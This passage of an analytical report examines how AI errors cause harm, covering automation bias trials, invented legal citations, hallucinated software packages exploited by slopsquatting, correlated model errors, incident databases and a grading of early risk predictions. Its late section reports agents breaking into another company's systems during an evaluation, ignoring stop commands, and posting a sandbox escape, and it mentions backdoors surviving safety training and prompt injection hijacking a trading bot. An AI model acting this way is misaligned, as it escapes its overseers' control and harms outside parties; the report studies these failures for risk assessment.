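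These figures assume that the checker does equally well on every kind of error. But two models trained on much of the same web text may have learned the same false dose, and the checker would then approve it. Giving the checker the approved dosing guide and telling it to use nothing else would reduce this risk.

A model that hallucinates less may not be better at checking facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's, but in The Decoder's initial fact-checking tests it verified only about a quarter of the statements, fewer than Gemini 3 Pro did (*Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Judging whether an answer abstains is easier than checking facts. On a sample of 120 responses, Jung and Gonen's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with four human markers about as well as the markers agreed with one another.

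### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models do better when the answer can be worked out, as in counting the letters in "DEEPSEEK". With the right documents, such a model might identify that a trial excluded kidney patients and adjust the dose. But reasoning can't supply a dose that the model never learned and the documents don't contain.

Early reasoning models sometimes hallucinated more. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety document published with the models, gives results on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures. The older o1 hallucinated on 16% of the questions, o3 on 33% and o4-mini on 48%. But o3 answered more questions correctly than o1, 59% against 47%. OpenAI attributed both results to o3 making more claims overall, true and false. Kalai and colleagues later reported that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially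 when reasoning. However, Jung and Gonen found that reasoning models often abstained less than smaller general-purpose models when asked about invented terms.

More reasoning does little to improve factual recall in the latest models. On the original AA-Omniscience questions, GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 44 at its "high" effort setting and 43 at the two settings above it. Claude Opus 5 rose from 35 to 37 at its highest setting. Paying for the longest reasoning therefore gives users very little extra protection against false answers to questions that depend on memory.

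## How a wrong output turns into harm

A nurse who sees the wrong dose, "500 mg", on the screen can still prevent harm by checking the dosing guide. The estimate of 100 harms in a million queries assumed that hospital reviewers would catch nine wrong doses in ten. Experiments suggest that people catch a much smaller share of plausible errors when they come from a machine they have learned to trust.

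### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning. A person with this bias may act on a wrong recommendation, or may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggestions from a simulated AI system that they believed was real. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

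| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists never rated the images without suggestions, so the gap combines the benefit of good advice with the damage from bad advice. Hospitals are also unlikely to buy a program that is wrong 30% of the time. Even so, the most experienced group got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong.

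In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, assessed 60 cases without AI and then the same cases six weeks later with a commercial program. In the 14 cases where the program missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the program to 39% with it.

The same readers did better on the 14 healthy cases that the program had wrongly flagged. Their specificity rose from 21% to 39%, so they clearly weren't just copying the program. They may have become less willing to recall women for further tests in the second round, which would also explain some of the missed cancers. The researchers suggest that, since readers can dismiss false alarms, developers should concentrate on reducing missed cancers, but without adding more marks to the images. AuntMinnie's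 *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers took a median of 34 seconds over cases with four or more marks and 25 seconds over cases with none.

Experience seems to help more in some tasks than in others. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked scans for aneurysms, which are weak spots in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

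Language models add to the difficulty because their advice comes with a fluent explanation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in mid-2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

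Doctors offered sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the doctors did equally well on the rest, their scores on the flawed cases were about 28 points lower. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average also includes doctors who ignored the advice.

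Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light's colour was based on the average rating from three language models from different families. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

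This is a useful gain, but the trial can't show whether the light or the benchmark figure produced it. The researchers had also planted the errors, so other models had a fair chance of spotting them. If ChatGPT had made an error by itself, the other models might share it, and the light would then be green.

According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch has proposed other safeguards, such as showing the probability of each output, teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The Pakistani trial suggests that teaching alone is not enough.

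Doctors may be less suggestible outside the laboratory. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments. They could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from those of doctors who hadn't. But the trial included no planted errors, so it doesn't show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

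### Courts, consultants and police

Courts provide the best-documented cases, because judges publish their reasons and anyone can look up a citation. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that generative AI invented, usually fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal AI company Vaquill (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

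Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* counts only fake citations that led to a decision, but it also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged and never confirmed. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 errors by the company LawDistrict. Invented cases made up 53%, wrong descriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. A search quickly exposes an invented case, but finding a wrong description requires reading the case. Wrong descriptions therefore probably make up a larger share of the errors that nobody has noticed.

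In a New York trademark dispute, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist, according to Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026). He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but had never checked the citations himself. When the judge demanded an explanation, he filed a response with another false citation. She found that he had acted in bad faith, and she entered a default judgment against his client, which lost without a ruling on the merits of its defence. She later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

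Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 77% of 250 Canadian proceedings involving case law invented by AI ended with a warning or no recorded sanction. The European Court of Human Rights was stricter with a Romanian lawyer, barring her from representing clients there for two years over fake cases (Legal Cheek, *European Court of Human Rights bans lawyer over fake cases*, 2026).

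The person responsible for catching errors can also introduce them. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an order from a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision and statements by fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The judge called the errors "clerical", but in October 2026 an appeals court threw out his later injunction and gave the case to another judge.

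Courts are better placed than most institutions to catch false citations, because the other side in a case has a strong motive to check them. Nobody had that motive when Deloitte wrote a report in 2025 for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. It cited academic works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication, when neither Deloitte nor the department had noticed them beforehand.

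Deloitte then corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a tool based on GPT-4o and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood. The false references led to a loss of money and trust but, if the department is right, did not change any policy. They also make it harder to know how carefully the rest of the work was done.

In Britain, a false AI output became part of the case for barring football supporters from a match. In late 2025, West Midlands Police gave local officials intelligence about supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, and the officials barred them from a November match at Aston Villa. The intelligence mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable first told Members of Parliament that the mistake came from a Google search. In January 2026,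 he acknowledged that it came from Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and he retired within days.

The police had other, disputed evidence about the supporters, so the invented match may not have caused the ban. The inspectorate of police found that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. This differs from automation bias because an officer who already expects trouble has little reason to question a match that seems to prove it, whatever its source. The chief constable's first explanation also shows how easily an institution can lose track of where a claim came from.

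### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone with an email address can publish a package on either registry, and neither reviews first-time uploads. When a language model writes code, it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. If someone has published malicious code under that name, a programmer who trusts the model will install it. A coding agent with permission to run commands may install it before anyone has read the name.

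Polluted data, wrong conclusions and hallucination can all contribute to an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting. A model hallucinates the name of a software package, and an attacker pollutes the registry that programmers and agents rely on by registering a package under that name. An agent then looks up the name, finds the package and wrongly concludes that it is the right one. Looking up names therefore protects an agent only until someone registers them.

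*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen and colleagues, 2024) was the first large measurement of how often models mention software packages that don't exist. It covered 16 models and 576,000 samples of code. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The models produced 205,474 different names for nonexistent packages.

Those models are now out of date. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026. He published his results in May and corrected them in November, after checking the package names against the live registries. The corrected hallucination rates run from 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, down from an original range of 4.62% to 6.10%. The biggest correction came from valid Python code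 that had been counted as wrong, because a package's name can differ from the name a program uses to load it.

GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate in 2024, 3.59%, so the best commercial models had not improved. The open model in the new test, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, far below the earlier average for open models. Churilov did not test agents that can search for packages, and such agents might make fewer of these errors. But the newer models may have seen the 2024 questions in training, which would make their rates look too low.

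Malicious packages have appeared under names that models invented, but Churilov reports no case in which someone installed malware because a model had invented its name. Of the 2,282 names that the five models invented, someone had registered 25 within about six months. One contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, and people may have registered some of them for research or to keep attackers out. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past, but attackers may have chosen those names to exploit typing errors rather than AI.

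People install software packages that models have made up. Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, uploaded a harmless, empty package under a name that models kept suggesting, and it got thousands of downloads.

If 4.5% of package mentions are invented and 1.1% of invented names get registered, about 5 mentions in 10,000 would lead to a newly registered package. If one in 25 of those packages contains malware, about 2 mentions in 100,000 would lead to malware. This estimate is rough because it treats every invented name as equally common, whereas a sensible attacker would register the names that models produce most often.

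Churilov's own list of the most widely shared names became public by mistake in April 2026, so he could test whether publication attracts attackers. About 1% of the names were registered, the same as for names he had not published. But the comparison was small, so it could have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10.5% or more.

### Whether such errors could cause a catastrophe

None of these cases came near a catastrophe, and in most of them somebody found the error in time to limit the damage. When an agent acts without review, nobody has the chance to do that. If the hospital assistant could enter prescriptions unchecked, the last factor in the hospital's chain would rise from 0.1 to 1, and the estimate would rise from 100 to 1,000 harms per million queries. One mistaken rule about kidney patients might also change all their prescriptions overnight. The severity of the harm depends largely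 on what the agent has permission to do and whether staff can undo it.

Reliance on a single model creates another danger, because many users can fail at once. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a serious dosing failure. If the failures are independent, about ten hospitals will have one in a typical year, and the chance that more than 30 do is less than one in a million. If all the hospitals use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 hospitals fail together once a century on average. They would then be unable to send patients to one another or borrow pharmacists. A risk assessment that reported only the average would not show this risk.

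Using several models helps less than one might expect, because the errors models make most often tend to be ones they share. All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 names. These were under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Churilov suggests that this overlap is partly because developers train on similar public text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

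People who must decide quickly have the least chance to check a system's output. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as a missile. British investigators found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system. Five months later, alarm software failed at an Ohio power company, and operators who saw no alarms did not realise that their lines were failing. This contributed to a blackout that affected about 50 million people.

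Neither accident involved a language model, but both show how automation bias can turn a technical fault into deaths or a regional emergency. A person can also keep such a fault from causing harm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more. He relied on knowledge from outside the system, and an officer whose other sources drew on that same system would have had less basis for doubting the warning.

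Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a less alarming view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread slowly through work where mistakes are dangerous, as earlier technologies did, because organisations need time to change their procedures and regulators demand evidence of safety. Companies also have reasons to avoid accidents. Self-driving car companies with poor safety records, for example, have done worse in the market than more careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor think familiar methods such as monitoring, limited permissions and fail-safe systems can control most accidents. They consider it more important to make institutions resilient than to predict rare disasters.

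The court cases mostly support them. Opposing lawyers and judges found the invented citations, and an appeals court dealt with a judge's bad order. Even a large simultaneous failure can be temporary. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Nearly all the computers were running again within two weeks.

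People who worry about correlated failure can cite the same outage, in which a single supplier's mistake affected airlines and hospitals around the world within hours. They can also cite measurements of shared errors between models. The Robodebt scheme counts against the expectation that institutions will absorb errors, because officials kept applying one wrong rule for years. But this side has no example of a language model's error harming many institutions at once.

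Narayanan and Kapoor have the stronger argument where institutions adopt AI slowly and keep reviewers who have time to consult another source. Their argument is weaker where an institution removes those reviewers to save money, or where the other source is a second model with the same errors. A hospital can use AI without doing either, and much of the disagreement is about how often managers will. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves warn against concentrating AI in a few hands because that creates single points of failure. The hospital can protect itself in practice by keeping a dosing guide that no language model wrote and pharmacists who still know how to use it.

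## How the predictions have been tested

Four kinds of evidence bear on the early predictions, and each can prove something different. A controlled experiment shows that a failure is possible. Souly's team planted a backdoor with 250 documents, but they added the documents to the training data themselves, so they didn't show that an outsider could. A field test shows that a failure occurs in a product people use. Germain's hot dog article fooled real chatbots within a day, though one success is weak evidence of how often such tricks work. An incident record shows that a failure has happened outside a test. A scored forecast shows that somebody predicted the failure and how confident they were.

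A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that a failure hasn't happened if the failure is hard to see. Anyone can look up an invented court case in a public filing, but the victim of a backdoor may mistake the result for an ordinary error. If only one in 50 successful poisonings were ever reported, there would be a 67% chance ($0.98^{20}$) that 20 of them would produce no reports.

### Scoring a forecast

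The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score,

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2,$$

where $f_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A 70% forecast of an event that occurs scores $(0.7-1)^2=0.09$. If the event doesn't occur, the score is 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

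Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who gives 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 95% can expect a worse score of 0.27.

Scoring a prediction requires a probability, a date and a criterion for deciding whether it came true. Most of the early lists had none of these, and the UK government did not apply its percentage scale to poisoning, pollution or hallucination.

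A few of its other claims can be scored. The analysts thought it "highly unlikely" (10–20%) that open-source models would be more capable than the leading commercial ones by 2025. In November 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in *Second Key Update* that freely downloadable models were still behind the leading closed ones, though by less than a year. If we take the middle of the range, 15%, the forecast scores about 0.02, which is very good.

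The claim that full automation of hacking was "unlikely" (25–35%) by 2025 is harder to score because the analysts didn't define "fully". A system that does everything except choose its victim might or might not count. At 30%, the forecast scores 0.09 if the event didn't happen and 0.49 if it did. The analysts also thought that unanticipated risks would "almost certainly" emerge. That forecast would score close to zero, but it would show little foresight, because it is hard to imagine 18 months in which it turned out false.

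### What the incident records count

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database, maintained by a non-profit organisation. The tracker described in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* adds classifications to the same incidents. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of news coverage. The largest collection is in *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

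| Record | How entries are made | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | People submit reports, mostly from the press; editors review them and group those about the same event | Highest entry number 1828, mid-November 2026 |
| MIT tracker | A language model classifies the database's incidents by cause, harm and severity | 1,600 incidents |
| OECD monitor | Software gathers news articles and sorts events into incidents and hazards | About 18,935 incidents and hazards, November 2026 |
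| RiskNet | Software screens news archives and groups articles about the same event | 54,386 incidents |

These records are not independent. The MIT tracker has no incidents of its own, and RiskNet includes reports from the AI Incident Database, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it seems.

The totals differ partly because people define incidents differently. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions include harm that could have happened but didn't. The standard of proof also varies. The OECD monitor's list of incidents includes a claim that an AI model had replaced most of a company's software developers, although the AI-generated explanation beside it describes the information as "unverified and anonymous".

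Double counting can inflate the totals. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents in March, or about four reports per incident. RiskNet's software is meant to group reports of the same incident, but it split 351 known incidents into 476. If it split incidents at the same rate throughout, its count of 54,386 incidents should be about 40,000.

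An incident database's coverage depends on what journalists write and what editors look for. About two-thirds of the reports behind RiskNet's incidents came from one commercial archive of Chinese news. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes noticing fake election videos in Kosovo and then searching local news for earlier cases, which produced a cluster of entries. The database added 101 entries from August to October 2025 and 148 from May to July 2026, but some of the newer entries concern old events. One covers Google's reported failure to send urgent warnings to millions of people before an earthquake in Turkey in February 2023.

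None of the records include how often people use AI without harm. Booth (2026), writing in TIME, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, to 2.25 times the original number. If use had grown fivefold in that time, the number of incidents per use would have fallen by more than half.

The share of incidents due to each of the three failures is therefore only a rough figure. In RiskNet, the nearest category to wrong conclusions is "lack of capability or robustness", which accounts for 19.8% of incidents. The nearest to hallucination is "false or misleading information" (11.1%), and the nearest to polluted data is security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems (9.1%). All three categories are broader than the failures they are matched with. The last covers every kind of attack on an AI system, so poisoning is probably a small part of it. The model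 that assigned the labels was also unreliable, scoring 0.58 on a measure that combines missed labels with wrong ones, where 1 is perfect.

In the AI Incident Database's batch for May to July 2026, 19 of the 148 entries (13%) concern failures in legal filings, journalism and other formal records, many of which involve invented citations or quotations. No entry's title mentions poisoned training data. Wrong conclusions appear in several groups of entries and include two wrongful arrests after reported errors in face recognition.

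According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the share of incidents due to lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025, while the share due to fraud and scams rose. A surge in fraud would lower every other share, so the fall doesn't show that AI systems became more reliable.

### The early claims, graded

In the table, "not yet" means that no confirmed case outside experiments appears in the evidence discussed so far.

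| Prediction | Shown by experiment | Happened in the field | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers will corrupt models through training data (Barreno and colleagues, 2006; Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Yes, with 250 documents in models of up to 13 billion parameters | Twitter users fed Tay hostile messages; no proven case in a commercial model's pretraining | Partly; mostly a laboratory result |
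| Attackers will plant backdoors in consumer models (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Yes, and some survived safety training | No confirmed case | Not yet; a laboratory result |
| Trusted data sources are hard to poison (London workshop, 2019) | Researchers found cheap routes into web datasets | Small amounts of protest text reached public archives | Partly; wrong about the open web |
| Altered road signs will mislead self-driving cars (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Yes, with image recognisers | Robotaxis have reportedly entered floods and roadworks, but with no attacker involved | Not yet; a laboratory result |
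| Systems will do badly in unfamiliar conditions (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) | Yes, with chest X-rays from other hospitals | Epic's first sepsis program missed 67% of cases at Michigan | Borne out |
| Systems that only make recommendations can do little harm (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) | Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions | False matches reportedly led to arrests | Partly; people often caught the error |
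| False medical and legal information will harm people (Weidinger and colleagues, 2021) | Models state many falsehoods in factual tests | More than 2,000 court cases; medical harm mostly alleged | Borne out in law, partly in medicine |
| Hostile text will hijack a model's output (UK government, 2023) | Yes, about half the time within ten tries | A message in Morse code reportedly made a trading bot send away $200,000 in tokens | Borne out |
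| People will trust fluent output too much (Janjeva and colleagues, 2023) | Doctors did worse with flawed advice | Invented material got past lawyers, consultants and police | Borne out |
| One attack will make many copies of a system fail together (Brundage and colleagues, 2018) | Models share many of their errors | No known case with a language model | Not yet |
| Generative AI will amplify old risks more than it creates new ones (UK government, 2023) | No experiment could settle it | Fraud is prominent in the records | Untestable |

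Predictions about accidents and careless use have been confirmed more often than predictions about sophisticated attacks, partly because accidents need no attacker and partly because they are easier to see. The lack of known cases is stronger evidence against attacks using altered road signs than against backdoors, because crash investigators would probably find an altered sign.

The London delegates correctly ranked fake audio and video above data poisoning. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of the incidents in the MIT tracker. The real gap may be smaller, however, because journalists can't see a poisoned model the way they can see a fake video.

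Security researchers concentrated on training data, so the lists understated the risk of an assistant fetching a page with false information while answering. The lists also included little about institutions that keep using a bad rule, as Australia did with Robodebt. Several left out hallucination.

### Agents that exceeded their authority

The most serious omission from the early predictions became clear in 2026, when AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised. In the main case, in July, OpenAI models reportedly broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Atherton's roundup.

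The roundup also lists other cases. In February, an agent called OpenClaw reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reportedly posted details of a way out of its closed test environment on public websites. In late October, agents that the company Trajectory Labs was testing tried to exploit weaknesses in the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch's report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces in part, describes three events. Epoch had not approved the first, and Trajectory gave no warning of it. Trajectory said the agents were publicly available models, but Epoch had not verified which ones and did not name any.

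Polluted data, a wrong conclusion or a hallucination may have played a part in these cases, but the cases can be explained without them. An agent with accurate information and sound reasoning can still do something its operator has forbidden. Better training data would probably not have kept OpenAI's models out of Hugging Face, but stricter limits on what they could access might have.

The early papers arguably did foresee this. Amodei and colleagues described a cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of removing it, so it scores well while failing at the task. Kumar and colleagues also listed this problem, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that broke into another company's systems to do better in an evaluation would be a clear case of it.

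The reply is right that a badly specified goal can lead a system to break rules, and both papers deserve more credit here than the lists that considered only human attackers. But their examples were mostly single robots or game-playing programs, and the harm fell on whoever was nearby. The papers didn't lead readers to expect that a model under evaluation would break into an outside company's systems. They also gave no date or probability, so readers can't tell whether such an event was considered likely by 2026 or only possible someday.

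### What experts rank highest now

OWASP published a new edition of its top ten risks for language-model applications in August 2026. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026), two leaders of the project, compared the expert votes behind the list with public incidents. About 29 practitioners had scored 20 candidate risks, and nearly all of the 6,639 incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities. Three language models sorted the incidents, and a statistical model corrected the counts for the language models' known errors.

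| Risk | Experts' rank out of 20 | Rank by incidents (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 12 (4–18) |
| Poisoning of an agent's stored memory | 4 | 16 (6–20) |
| Misinformation, including hallucination | 13 | 2 (1–5) |
| Deliberate misuse of language models | 17 | 8 (3–15) |

The two rankings barely agree. Their agreement score is 0.20 (90% range −0.16 to 0.57), where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

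The gap over misinformation doesn't show that the experts were wrong, because many of those incidents are deepfakes and deliberate disinformation, not language model errors. The incidents also come mainly from a small set of 342 news-based records, and the researchers never measured how accurately the language models had sorted that set.

Prompt injection may rank low among incidents because defences stop most attempts. Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers still succeeded about half the time within ten tries. If the tries were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. A defence can therefore stop 93% of single attempts in a test and still give little protection against someone who can keep trying.

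The final list gives votes three times the weight of incidents, but it ranks data poisoning by votes alone because Lambros and Wilson could not estimate how many poisoning incidents their data had missed. Poisoning is in the middle group, with software supply chain weaknesses and "excessive agency", which means giving an AI system more freedom to act than it needs. Excessive agency is the only risk that has clearly moved up since the 2025 edition. Misinformation is among the last four.

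Twenty-nine security practitioners are a small, specialised group, and a similar survey of doctors or judges might well rank hallucination much higher. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a larger survey, in which 272 experts estimated the likelihood of each level of harm over five years. Because those estimates have probabilities and an end date, people can score them after the five years if they agree on how to measure the harm. The OWASP ranking has neither, so if attacks on agents' stored memory are still rare in 2030, its voters could say that they ranked the danger correctly and that the warning worked.
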